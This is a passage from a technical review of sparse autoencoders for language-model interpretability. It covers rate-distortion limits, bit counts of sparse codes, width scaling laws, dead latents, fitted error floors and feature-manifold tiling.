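Nesting has had mixed results in tests with known features. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *SynthSAEBench* data, Matryoshka dictionaries recovered features best despite their poor reconstruction. Their latents detected the matching features with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of up to about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.97, so the activations contained more information about the features than any of the dictionaries extracted. In the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, the Matryoshka dictionary was among the three types that recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. The features in that experiment were independent, while about two thirds of those in *SynthSAEBench* belonged to hierarchies, which nesting is designed for. Even with nesting, separate training runs, or runs at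 different sparsities, may learn different features, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out.

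## Counting the code in bits

The number of latents is a poor measure of how much information a code can carry. A 32-bit latent can take about four billion values, while a binary latent can take only two. In a sparse code, which latents are active also carries information.

*Rate-distortion theory*, founded by Claude Shannon, measures all such codes in bits. The *rate* is the average number of bits in the code, and the *distortion* is the reconstruction error. For a given distribution of data, the theory gives the lowest distortion that any encoder and decoder can achieve at each rate. The size of the decoder doesn't count towards the rate.

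### The least error for a given number of bits

For a Gaussian number with variance σ² and a code of *R* bits, the lowest possible mean squared error is

$$D(R)=\sigma^2\,2^{-2R}.$$

Each extra bit cuts the minimum error to a quarter, so one bit leaves at least 25% of the variance unexplained. In the obvious one-bit code, the encoder sends the sign of the number and the decoder outputs 0.80σ or −0.80σ, the averages of the two halves (Cover and Thomas, 1991, *Elements of Information Theory*). This code leaves 36% of the variance unexplained, which is more than the minimum.

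Getting down to 25% requires coding many numbers together, even if they are independent. Rounding each number separately restricts the reconstructions to a rectangular grid, and grids fill high-dimensional space inefficiently. (An activation has thousands of coordinates, so there is plenty to code together.)

If the variances differ, the best code spends its bits unevenly. Let the data be Gaussian with variance $\lambda_i$ along the *i*-th principal direction. The rule, called *reverse water-filling*, sets a level θ and gives

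$$D=\sum_i \min(\lambda_i,\theta),\qquad R=\sum_{\lambda_i>\theta}\tfrac12\log_2\frac{\lambda_i}{\theta}.$$

Directions with variance below θ get no bits, and every other direction has error θ. Take variances of 6, 3 and 1, with θ = 1.5. The first direction gets one bit, the second gets half a bit on average, and the third gets none. The total error is 1.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 4, which is 40% of the total variance of 10. PCA with one latent also leaves 40% unexplained, but its latent is an exact real number, which would take infinitely many bits.

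MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluating R(D). Lossy Source-Channel separation* shows that no distribution needs more bits than a Gaussian with the same variance to reach the same error. The possible saving over the Gaussian is at most the *relative entropy* between the two distributions, a measure of how much they differ. For data that lie exactly on a curve or on a set of flat pieces, the relative entropy is infinite, so the theorem does not limit the saving.

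The worst-case result also holds for vectors with a given covariance matrix. If a code gets below the Gaussian limit for that matrix, the data must have structure that the covariance doesn't capture. Staying above the limit doesn't rule out such structure.

### One-bit latents

Shevchenko, Kögler and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits of Two-layer Autoencoders, and Achieving Them with Gradient Methods*, calculate how close a simple autoencoder gets to the limit. Each latent is the sign of a linear function of the input, so a code of width *n* has exactly *n* bits. The decoder is linear, and the data are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. With *r* = *n*/*d* bits per dimension, the least unexplained variance is

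$$1-\frac{2}{\pi}\,r\quad (r\le 1),\qquad \frac{\pi/2-1}{r+\pi/2-1}\quad (r>1,\ \text{large } d).$$

For *r* up to 1, the best encoder records the sign of the input along each of *n* perpendicular directions. Each sign explains 2/π, or about 64%, of the variance along its direction, as in the one-bit code for a single number.

| Bits per dimension *r* | One-bit autoencoder | Best possible code |
|---|---|---|
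| 0.5 | 68% | 50% |
| 1 | 36% | 25% |
| 2 | 22% | 6% |
| 4 | 12% | 0.4% |

Adding latents beyond *n* = *d* reduces the error only in rough proportion to 1/*r*, while the limit falls exponentially.

For *r* below 1, the gap comes from the encoder rounding each direction separately. Shevchenko and colleagues prove that gradient methods reach the optimum in this range, so poor training does not explain the gap. A more sophisticated decoder wouldn't help either, if the encoder keeps its randomly rotated perpendicular directions. For *r* above 1, an iterative decoding algorithm does better than the linear decoder, though still not as well as the best possible code.

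When the variances are unequal, the autoencoder uses the directions with the most variance first, much as in water-filling. Predictions based only on the covariance matrix closely matched the errors of autoencoders trained on small images, even though the images are not Gaussian.

That match suggests that a one-bit autoencoder may miss structure beyond the covariance. *Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders* (Kögler, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2024) proves this for sparse data in which each coordinate is zero with probability 1 − *p* and otherwise Gaussian, with each coordinate scaled to have variance 1. An ideal code would exploit the zeros, but with a linear decoder and *r* below 1, gradient descent reaches the same error as on ordinary Gaussian data, 1 − (2/π)*r*. Each latent is the sign of a sum over many coordinates, and such a sum is nearly Gaussian even when many of its terms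 are zero.

Applying a suitable nonlinear function to each output coordinate lowers the error at every sparsity level. A three-layer decoder modelled on a known decoding algorithm came close to the best possible result for that type of encoder. An ordinary deep network did no better than the single nonlinearity, which Kögler and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training the network.

The linear decoder does benefit from some sparse data. If the nonzero coordinates all have the same size and make up more than about 64% of all coordinates, training aligns each latent with one coordinate, and the error falls below the Gaussian value. The result also doesn't carry over directly to sparse autoencoders, because their latents can be exactly zero and otherwise vary in magnitude, and a linear decoder can use sparsity that the code already expresses.

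### The bits in a sparse code

A sparse code selects a few directions and then gives a position along each. This resembles a code for data that fall into several Gaussian clusters. *PrismQuant* (2026) shows that if the encoder and decoder are both given the cluster, the best code uses the same water level for every cluster. Otherwise the code also has to identify the cluster, which takes extra bits.

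In a sparse autoencoder, identifying the active latents is usually the larger part of the cost. With *n* latents, *k* of them active, and *b* bits for each magnitude, the code needs at most about

$$\log_2\binom{n}{k}+k\,b$$

bits. For *n* = 131,072 and *k* = 32, the first term is 426 bits. With 4-bit magnitudes the second is 128, for a total of 554.

Doubling *n* adds one bit per active latent, or 32 in total. One more active latent adds about 12 bits for its identity and 4 for its magnitude. Doubling the dictionary therefore costs as much as two more active latents, which helps explain why width is a weak lever at fixed sparsity. (These counts treat all latents as equally common. Real frequencies vary by orders of magnitude, so an efficient code would give common latents shorter names and use fewer bits.)

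The right value of *b* has to be found by experiment. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) set it to zero by forcing every active latent to equal 1. Reconstruction got worse, so the magnitudes had carried useful information. Some of that information seems to have moved into the choice of which latents are active. In transcoders (which predict a layer's output from its input) trained on one small language model, the most frequent binary latent was active on more than half of all tokens, while no ordinary latent exceeded 10%. A latent that is active half the time can carry a full bit per token, compared with about 0.01 bits for one that is active once in a thousand tokens. The very frequent latents were hard to interpret. Binary latents scored better on interpretability when every latent counted equally, but slightly worse when frequent latents counted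 more.

### Which Gaussian to compare with

The 554 bits come to 0.24 bits per dimension if *d* = 2,304. On Gaussian data with equal variance in every direction, any code of that size leaves at least $2^{-0.48}$, or 72%, of the variance unexplained. Dictionaries for real activations leave far less. For example, the BatchTopK dictionary that Bussmann and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B left 28% unexplained with 40 active latents.

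The gap is less impressive than it looks because the variances of real activations are very unequal, so a Gaussian with a similar covariance matrix is a fairer comparison. For eigenvalues proportional to 1/*i*, which roughly fit the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, water-filling allocates 554 bits to about the first 770 directions and leaves only 25% of the variance unexplained.

The table shows the same calculation for two trained dictionaries, assuming 4-bit magnitudes. The last row leaves out the first principal component, as Delisle and Tan did in their measurement.

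| Dictionary, *d* = 2,304 | Bits | Limit, equal variances | Limit, eigenvalues ∝ 1/*i* | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 latents, 32 active | 554 | 72% | 25% | – |
| 65,536 latents, 40 active (Bussmann and colleagues) | 641 | 68% | 23% | 28% |
| 9,216 latents, 64 active (Delisle and Tan) | 803 | 62% | 23% | 21% |

Both measured errors are far below the limit for equal variances, but this only confirms that the variances are unequal, which PCA shows more directly. One dictionary's error is slightly above the limit for the correlated Gaussian, and the other's is slightly below it. The second difference is too small to mean much, because the 1/*i* spectrum is only approximate and 7-bit magnitudes would also lower that limit to 21%.

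So these errors are not clear evidence of structure beyond the covariance. They aren't evidence against it either, because the limit applies to an ideal code, and a sparse autoencoder trained on Gaussian data with the same covariance would probably do worse than that limit. Training one on such data is the more direct test.

One outlying direction can make the bit count almost meaningless. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, consider a public GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, which explains 93% of the variance. With 7-bit magnitudes they get 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending all 768 coordinates at the same precision. (Their formula, *k*(*b* + log₂ *n*), also pays for listing the active latents in a particular order. Without that, the total is about 1,100.)

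But Delisle and Tan found about 97% of the variance in GPT-2's middle layer along a single direction. If the 93% figure includes variance along that direction, an ideal Gaussian code could reach 93% with 2.3 bits by encoding only that direction.

### Bits are not the only limit

Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider the sparse extreme, a dictionary with one latent for every possible 128-token text. They calculate that it needs 13,993 bits per token. Their formula gives 7 + 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 2,006, so they seem to have multiplied the two terms instead of adding them. The extreme code is still longer than 1,405 bits, as they argue, but by much less than their figure implies.

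GPT-2 computes each activation from the text up to that point, so a decoder that contains GPT-2 can recompute it exactly from that text. Specifying the text takes at most 15.6 bits per token, or about 1,000 bits on average over the positions in a 128-token passage. This is slightly less than the sparse code uses for an approximate copy, even when the bits for ordering are left out. A shortage of bits therefore can't fully explain the dictionary's error. Its linear decoder and one-layer encoder also limit the copy's accuracy.

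The number of bits needed also depends on how the reconstruction will be used. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) compresses GPT-2's activations partway through the network and measures perplexity instead of squared error. One learned code used 150 bits per token and gave the same perplexity as the uncompressed activations, which take 12,288 bits per token. Activations from deeper in the network needed more bits. The result doesn't show how much variance 150 bits would explain.

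### Choosing a dictionary by description length

Researchers can also use bit counts to choose between dictionaries. Under the *minimum description length* principle, the best code is the shortest one that is accurate enough. Ayonrinde and colleagues apply it by training dictionaries of different widths and sparsities to the same error, rounding the latents as coarsely as that error allows, and adding up the bits.

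On images of handwritten digits, about 5 bits per active latent were enough. Very wide and sparse dictionaries had latents that resembled whole digits, and their codes were long because identifying a latent took many bits. Narrow, dense dictionaries had latents for small fragments, and most of the bits in their codes were used for magnitudes. A dictionary between these extremes gave the shortest code, and its latents looked like pen strokes. However, the experiment used images, not activations, and the latents were judged by eye.

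They also argue that description length can discourage feature splitting. A latent that is on with probability *p* costs

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits on average, ignoring its magnitude. Suppose two independent features are each present 10% of the time. Two latents, one per feature, cost 0.94 bits. Adding a third latent for the combination, and switching off the other two when it is active, reduces the average number of active latents from 0.20 to 0.19 but raises the cost to 0.95 bits. Sparsity therefore favours splitting here and description length doesn't. If the features occur together 8% of the time, splitting wins on both counts, at 0.69 bits.

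Minimizing description length can still favor absorption. In the earlier example, a parent feature is present in 25% of activations and a child in 5%, always together with the parent. Encoding separate latents for parent and child takes 1.10 bits. With absorption, where the parent's latent is off whenever the child's is on, it takes 1.01 bits. The correct latents take fewer bits, 0.99, only if the code leaves out the child's latent whenever the parent's is off. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose tree-shaped dictionaries for this purpose.

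These preferences all depend on how the code treats dependence between latents. The split and unsplit dictionaries carry the same information, so an ideal joint code for all the latents would be the same length for both. The same is true with and without absorption. The reason to code each latent separately and add the lengths is that people need to understand each latent by itself. This requirement is reasonable, but it comes from interpretability, not information theory.

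Some papers discuss rate and distortion without counting bits. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the L1 norm of the code as the rate. Halving every latent and doubling every decoder direction would halve this "rate" without changing the information in the code. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) uses the average number of active latents, which leaves out the extra bits that a wider dictionary requires.

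Their measure is still useful for studying the price of clean latents, meaning latents that each match a single feature. In their simplified model, features have perpendicular directions of length 1 and are either present or absent. A clean latent removes one unit of squared error each time it is active, so

$$\text{error}+\text{active latents}=\text{average number of features present}.$$

When two features are both present, a single latent that merges them can remove two units of error. If features occur together often enough, merging therefore improves the trade-off between active latents and error, and a dictionary restricted to clean latents needs either more active latents or a larger error. Without the simplifying assumptions, Mencattini and colleagues prove only that requiring cleaner latents can never improve the best achievable trade-off. The requirement may not worsen it at all,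 and the size of any effect depends on how often features occur together in the data.

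## How error falls as the dictionary widens

Widening a sparse autoencoder's dictionary lowers its error slowly and fairly predictably. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-known formula for this in 2024, using TopK dictionaries with up to 16 million latents, trained on activations from a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4. The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) gives their result as the scaling law for TopK autoencoders.

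### The GPT-4 formula

The formula gives the unexplained variance *L* for a dictionary of width *n* with *k* active latents:

$$L(n,k)=e^{\alpha+\beta_k\ln k+\beta_n\ln n+\gamma\ln k\,\ln n}+e^{\zeta+\eta\ln k},$$

with α = −0.50, β<sub>k</sub> = 0.26, β<sub>n</sub> = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. It is easier to read with *k* held fixed. It then has the form $L=A\,n^{-a}+B$, where

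$$A=0.61\,k^{0.26},\qquad a=0.017+0.042\ln k,\qquad B=0.27\,k^{-0.085}.$$

The first term is a power law in the width, and *a* is its exponent. Because γ is negative, *a* grows with *k*, so extra width helps more when more latents are active. *A* also grows with *k*, which by itself would raise the error, but the larger exponent outweighs this in any dictionary wider than about 500 latents. *B*, the error floor, falls by only 6% each time *k* doubles.

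At *k* = 32 the formula becomes $L=1.49\,n^{-0.163}+0.20$:

| Width *n* | Part above the floor | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| 16,384 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| 131,072 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Doubling the width removes 11% of the part above the floor, and halving that part takes about 71 times as many latents. (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trace such exponents to how common the features are and what shape they have.)

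At a width of 131,072, doubling the number of active latents from 32 to 64 lowers the error from 0.42 to 0.37, about as much as making the dictionary four times wider. With 4-bit magnitudes, however, the extra active latents add about 490 bits per token, while the extra width adds only 64. Widening the dictionary therefore achieves about the same error with a shorter code, though it takes far more training.

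### Training to convergence or to a compute budget

The formula describes dictionaries that Gao and colleagues trained until the error had practically stopped falling. The number of training tokens needed to reach that point grew with the width $n$, roughly as $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4 and $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 Small. At the GPT-4 rate, doubling the width requires about 57% more tokens. Each token also takes about twice as much computation to process, so the total computation roughly triples.

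Gao and colleagues point out that this trend must eventually break. Each token updates only the *k* latents it activates, so the training signal per latent shrinks as the dictionary widens. This signal would drop by more than 80% between 131,072 and 16.8 million latents.

In a second series they looked for the lowest error at each compute budget, whether or not training had converged. The result was

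$$L=0.09+0.056\,C^{-0.084},$$

where *C* is the compute as a fraction of what GPT-4's pretraining used. Halving the part above 0.09 takes about 3,800 times as much compute. They call this approach "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders, partly because users want the latents more than the reconstructions.

The 16-million-latent dictionary belongs with the second series. Gao and colleagues trained it on 40 billion tokens but lacked the compute to reach convergence, so they left it out of the converged series. The table's 0.30 for that width comes from the formula, and no one has measured it.

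### Dead latents

A dictionary's nominal width can greatly exceed the number of latents it uses. Some latents stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues call a latent *dead* if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. TopK sends a gradient only to the latents it selects, so training cannot improve a latent that never makes the top *k*. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in a GPT-2 dictionary of 2 million latents. Gao and colleagues also cite a dictionary by Templeton and colleagues in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

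Initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding an auxiliary loss reduced the share of dead latents to 7% in the 16-million-latent dictionary. The auxiliary loss trains a few hundred of the dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones, which gives those dead latents a gradient again. This loss adds about 10% to training compute.

The same recipe can fail on other activations. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, with identical settings, almost no latents were dead on GPT-2 but 72% were dead on the protein-structure model AlphaFold3. The paper traces the difference to coordinates whose mean is large compared with their variation. These give every activation nearly the same large offset, so a latent pointing away from it gets a negative input on every token from initialization.

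Adding latents does not solve this. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), tripling a 16k-latent dictionary for Qwen3-8B raised the dead share from 77% to 89%. The number of live latents therefore rose only from about 3,700 to 5,200. A 16k dictionary that scored latents by cosine similarity had 28% dead, which leaves nearly 12,000 alive. (These were short runs of 50 million tokens.)

Dead latents are especially common in very sparse codes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw more of them at 15 active latents than at higher values, above all in Matryoshka dictionaries and even with the auxiliary loss. Many of these latents still fired, but too rarely to count as alive. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) found that width had no measurable effect on the error of its sparsest dictionaries, and gives dead latents as a possible reason.

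### Why the formula needs a small *k*

The true error goes to zero as *k* approaches *d*, but the formula's floor shrinks far too slowly to match and would still be 12% at *k* = 10,000.

The breakdown starts well before *k* = *d*. In GPT-2 Small, where *d* = 768, Gao and colleagues found that the trends began to deviate around *k* = 256. By *k* = 512, many latents were active on a large share of tokens, much like principal components, and widening the dictionary reduced the error far less.

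The TopK results for Gemma-2-2B (*d* = 2,304) in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) show the same thing in more detail. The table compares the drop in error from 4,096 to 65,536 latents with the drop the GPT-4 formula gives for the same widths.

| *k* | Drop, GPT-4 formula | Drop, Gemma-2-2B | Live latents, narrow | Live latents, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25% | 27% | 4,100 | 57,400 |
| 80 | 28% | 26% | 4,100 | 52,200 |
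| 160 | 31% | 24% | 4,100 | 43,300 |
| 320 | 34% | 6% | 2,700 | 16,700 |
| 640 | 36% | none | 950 | 1,700 |

With 40 and 80 active latents, the formula predicts the error surprisingly well for a model it was not fitted to. With 640, widening the dictionary does not reduce the error. Even the wide dictionary uses fewer latents than the activations' 2,304 dimensions, so it is in effect undercomplete and the PCA limit applies again.

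### Larger subject models

Gao and colleagues also trained autoencoders on activations from a series of models that share GPT-4's design. With *k* fixed at 32, larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error. The exponent was also smaller for larger models, so error fell more slowly as the dictionary widened. They report an exponent of about 0.26 for GPT-2 Small, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4 from the formula at *k* = 32.

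The likely reason is that a larger model represents more properties of the text. A dictionary of a given width covers a smaller share of them, and 32 active latents describe a smaller share of those present on any one token. No one has counted these properties, so this is a guess.

Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) also found higher error in a larger model. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, they trained TopK dictionaries of 32k latents, with 32 active, on three Qwen3 models. The dictionary left 20% of the variance unexplained in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 26% in the 8-billion-parameter one. The paper used a single width for these models, so its results can't confirm that the exponent gets worse as models grow.

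### Fits on newer models and architectures

Koriagin and colleagues also trained BatchTopK dictionaries of four widths on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, again with 32 active latents. After 1.28 billion training tokens, the unexplained variance was 34.7% at 16k latents, 31.9% at 32k, 29.7% at 64k and 28.0% at 128k. The relative drop from 16k to 128k is 19%, and the GPT-4 formula gives 17% for the same widths.

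A simple way to compare studies is to plot total error, including the floor, against dictionary width on logarithmic axes and measure the slope. A downward slope of 0.10 means that doubling the width reduces the error by about 7%.

| Dictionaries | *k* | Widths | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TopK (formula of Gao and colleagues) | 32 | 16k to 128k | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, BatchTopK (Koriagin and colleagues) | 32 | 16k to 128k | 0.10 |
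| Gemma-2-2B, TopK (*Rational Sparse Autoencoder*) | 40 | 4k to 64k | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B, JumpReLU (Zaher and colleagues) | 50 | from 16k to 64k or 128k | about 0.15 |

The last row comes from Zaher and colleagues, who fitted a separate law at each layer to the 844 public Gemma Scope dictionaries. The value is for the layers five sixths of the way through, the same relative depth as in GPT-4. It shows error falling somewhat faster with width than in the GPT-4 formula, where the whole error has a slope of about 0.10 at *k* = 50. Zaher and colleagues describe their value as close to the GPT-4 exponent of 0.181 at that sparsity, but that exponent applies only to the part of the error above the floor, and their fit has no floor.

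Gao and colleagues found that error falls faster with width for TopK than for ReLU, but there is little evidence that architectures newer than TopK change the rate. At 32k latents and equal sparsity, Koriagin and colleagues measured 68.1% explained variance for TopK and 68.0% for BatchTopK. Their JumpReLU dictionary reached 76.3%, but with about 100 active latents instead of 32. These results compare explained variance at a single width, so they don't show how quickly error falls as width increases. Testing that would require training several architectures at several widths, with equal sparsity and enough data for each, which the studies above did not do.

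The newest open dictionaries also leave unresolved whether error levels off at a floor as width grows. Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters and adds a Matryoshka loss. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries at two widths, 16k and 262k. Two widths are enough to estimate a slope, but at least three are needed to distinguish the scaling exponent from an error floor.

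### How much a fitted floor is worth

Gao and colleagues had expected the error to approach zero, since an infinitely wide dictionary can copy every activation, but they added the floor because it made the fit substantially better. The floor therefore describes how the curve bends over the widths people have trained, not the error that dictionaries would reach at infinite width.

The floor bends the curve only slightly. At *k* = 32, a power law with no floor can be drawn through the GPT-4 formula's values at 2,048 and 131,072 latents. At 16,384 latents, halfway between them on a log scale, this plain law gives an error of 0.514 and the formula gives 0.507. Over this 64-fold range of widths, the evidence for a 20% floor is therefore a difference of 0.7 percentage points. The gap is wider at 16.8 million latents, where the plain law gives 0.26 and the formula 0.30, but the only dictionary of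 that size did not converge.

Different fits to the same activations also give different error floors. The compute series has a floor of 0.09, while the joint formula's floor is between 0.16 and 0.20 for every *k* from 32 to 512, the range of the fit. As compute grows, the compute series should approach the same limit as the joint formula, so at least one of the floors is wrong unless the series used a *k* outside that range.

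*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fits an extended version of the formula to dictionaries of only three widths, 16k, 32k and 65k. The extra variable is the number of latents kept when the dictionary is cut short. For a full dictionary at *k* = 32, the constants imply a floor of 0.08 and an exponent of 0.007, so width would hardly affect the error. The fit still has an *R*² of 0.978, which shows that a good overall fit doesn't guarantee that the individual constants are meaningful.

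A limited training budget can create a floor by itself. If wide dictionaries are further from convergence than narrow ones, their error is too high and the curve flattens early. The Llama results at two training budgets show how much this matters. Under a power law with a floor, each doubling of width gains a constant fraction of the previous gain. With 1.28 billion tokens, the three doublings gained 2.8, 2.2 and 1.7 points of explained variance, and extrapolating the series indefinitely gives a floor of about 22%. With 640 million tokens, they gained 2.8, 1.9 and 1.2 points, which gives a floor of about 27%. Koriagin and colleagues' law, which has a separate term for limited data, gives a floor of 24%. The lowest error they observed was 28%.

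Repeating data has an even stronger effect. When Koriagin and colleagues trained on 1 million distinct activations, each seen 128 times, dictionaries of 16k, 32k and 64k latents explained 58.0%, 58.7% and 58.6% of the variance. From these results alone, the error would appear to have a floor of about 41%.

The Gemma Scope dictionaries have this problem in a milder form. Lieberum and colleagues trained them on 4 billion tokens at widths up to 16k, 8 billion at widths from 32k to 524k, and 16 billion at 1 million. If 4 billion tokens was enough at 16k and the requirement grows as $n^{0.65}$, the 131k dictionaries were trained on about half the tokens required, the 524k ones on a fifth and the 1 million ones on a quarter. Before fitting floors, Zaher and colleagues discarded points where a wider dictionary had a higher error or the trend was otherwise irregular. Most of these points were at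 the two largest widths.

Only six of the 68 layers had enough widths to fit a floor. For the three in Gemma 2 2B, including a floor raised the exponent from 0.12–0.23 to 0.38–0.40. With the higher exponents, halving the error above the floor takes about six times as many latents, compared with 71 times in the GPT-4 formula at *k* = 32. Much of that gap may come from differences between the fitted floors.

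## Why wider dictionaries stop helping

The fitted width laws describe how slowly the error falls, but they don't explain why. Researchers have proposed four explanations:

- **Rare features.** The features that a dictionary still lacks are rare, so each new latent helps on fewer tokens.
- **Tiling.** Training keeps giving extra latents to common multi-dimensional features, and rare features go without.
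- **Curvature.** Activations lie on curved surfaces, and a sum of a few fixed directions can only produce flat ones.
- **Noise.** Part of each activation has no structure that a dictionary could use.

All four predict a curve that flattens, so its shape alone can't decide between them.

### Rare features

Michaud and colleagues turn the first explanation into a calculation. They assume that an activation is a sum of features, that each latent serves only one feature, and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The losses on the separate features then simply add up. If feature *i* is present on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens and has $n_i$ latents, the expected loss is

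$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i),\qquad \sum_i n_i=n,$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on feature *i* when it is present. Training a dictionary becomes a matter of dividing *n* latents among the features.

In the simplest case, every feature is a single direction that is either absent or present at strength 1. Without a latent, the squared error on the feature is 1. One latent reduces it to 0, and further latents add nothing. The best dictionary therefore has one latent for each of the *n* most common features. If the frequencies follow a power law, $p_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the remaining error is the total frequency of all the other features:

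$$\sum_{i>n}p_i\;\propto\;\int_n^\infty i^{-(1+\alpha)}\,di=\frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

So the error is a power law in the width, with exponent α. To match the GPT-4 exponent of 0.163 at *k* = 32, the frequencies would have to fall as $i^{-1.163}$. The 100,000th latent would then reduce the error about 1/210 as much as the 1,000th.

The idea comes from a theory of language models. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that networks learn discrete skills in order of how often each skill is useful, and that a power law in these frequencies produces the power law in the loss. There is some direct support for this in dictionaries, since Templeton and colleagues found that theirs learned latents for concepts roughly in order of how often the concepts occur in the data.

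The model leaves two parts of the GPT-4 fit unexplained. The fitted exponent rises from 0.16 at *k* = 32 to 0.25 at *k* = 256, but the frequencies of features in GPT-4 can't depend on how many latents an autoencoder may use. The fit also has a floor, while the model's $n^{-\alpha}$ goes to zero. Both gaps may arise because the model doesn't limit the number of active latents. If a token contains more than *k* features, a TopK autoencoder has to leave some out even when every feature has its own latent.

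### Tiling a multi-dimensional feature

Some properties vary along more than one direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama-3.1-8B's activations for days of the week, temperatures, colours and other graded concepts form smooth curves and surfaces, called *feature manifolds*. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's output probabilities changed gradually too.

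Four latents, one for each direction along two axes, are enough to reconstruct a circle exactly. But when Michaud and colleagues trained L1-penalized ReLU autoencoders on a circle, the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents, each active on only a short arc, a pattern called *tiling*.

Most of the gain comes from a lower sparsity penalty. With four latents at right angles, the latents at angle φ sum to |cos φ| + |sin φ|, which averages 1.27. With many latents, every point lies close to one of their directions, and the sum approaches 1. On a sphere in eight dimensions, the average for latents at right angles is 2.3, so tiling can reduce the penalty much more.

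To see how tiling affects rare features, suppose that the loss on every feature falls as $L_i(n_i)=n_i^{-\beta}$. A small β means that extra latents keep reducing the loss on a feature for a long time. (This α and β are unrelated to the constants of the same name in the GPT-4 formula.) At the optimum, moving a latent from one feature to another can't lower the loss, so the gain from one more latent, $p_i\,\beta\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$, must be the same for every feature that has latents. This gives

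$$n_i\;\propto\;p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}\;\propto\;i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}.$$

How the latents are divided depends on whether the last exponent is steeper than −1. If α is smaller than β, the exponent is shallower than −1, and most latents go to the long tail of rarer features. If β is smaller than α, the exponent is steeper than −1, so the sum over all features converges and the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents however wide the dictionary becomes. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the most common feature gets about a third of the latents.

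| | α < β | β < α |
|---|---|---|
| Loss falls as | $n^{-\alpha}$ | $n^{-\beta}$ |
| Number of features found grows as | $n$ | $n^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ |
| Features found with ten times the latents, for α = 0.5 | 10 times as many | 5 times as many (β = 0.05) |

The smaller of α and β always sets the rate. A measured exponent of 0.16 could therefore be either one.

A single manifold can cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary in which the most common feature is a manifold with loss $n^{-\beta}$ and every other feature needs just one latent, with α = 0.5. When β was far below α, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents all went to the manifold.

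The same balance of gains explains the number. When β = 0.05, the 97-millionth latent on the manifold still lowers the loss by about $2\times10^{-10}$ times $p_1$, the frequency of the manifold. A latent for the feature of rank *i* lowers it by $i^{-1.5}$ times $p_1$, which falls to the same value at a rank of about 2.9 million. Beyond that rank, adding another latent to the manifold lowers the loss more than giving a feature its own latent.

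The allocation model adapts a theory from Brill (2024), *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, in which a neural network divides its capacity among clusters of data. Brill also derives the frequencies using percolation theory (the mathematics of randomly connected clusters), and gets α = 1 for high-dimensional data at the point where one giant cluster is about to form. If language-model features followed that law, the exponent of 0.16 would have to be β, and dictionaries would be wasting most of their latents. But nobody has shown that these clusters correspond to dictionary features.

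### Whether real dictionaries tile

For hollow spheres of dimension 6 to 8, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of roughly 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents. That is below almost any plausible α, so a wider dictionary could use most of its added latents to fit these manifolds more finely instead of representing new features.

However, real features usually vary in strength, while points on a hollow sphere all have the same length. When the lengths varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, enough for a positive and a negative direction along each axis. The manifold then takes only a few latents, and β is effectively infinite. Michaud and colleagues consider this probably the strongest argument against the harmful regime.

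The likely reason is that a ReLU or JumpReLU latent has a fixed threshold, so it can't select the same small range of directions for vectors of every length. For vectors of length 1, a threshold of 0.9 selects those within 26° of the latent's direction. For vectors of length 2, the same threshold selects everything within 63°, and for vectors of length 0.5 it selects nothing.

TopK works differently because it ranks the latents against one another. Doubling the activation doesn't change the ranking, apart from the effect of biases. Bhalla and colleagues found this difference in dictionaries for Llama, where TopK latents divide the space by angle and L1-trained latents divide it along flat boundaries. Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders on these shapes, so the reassuring result may not hold for the TopK dictionaries behind the GPT-4 formula.

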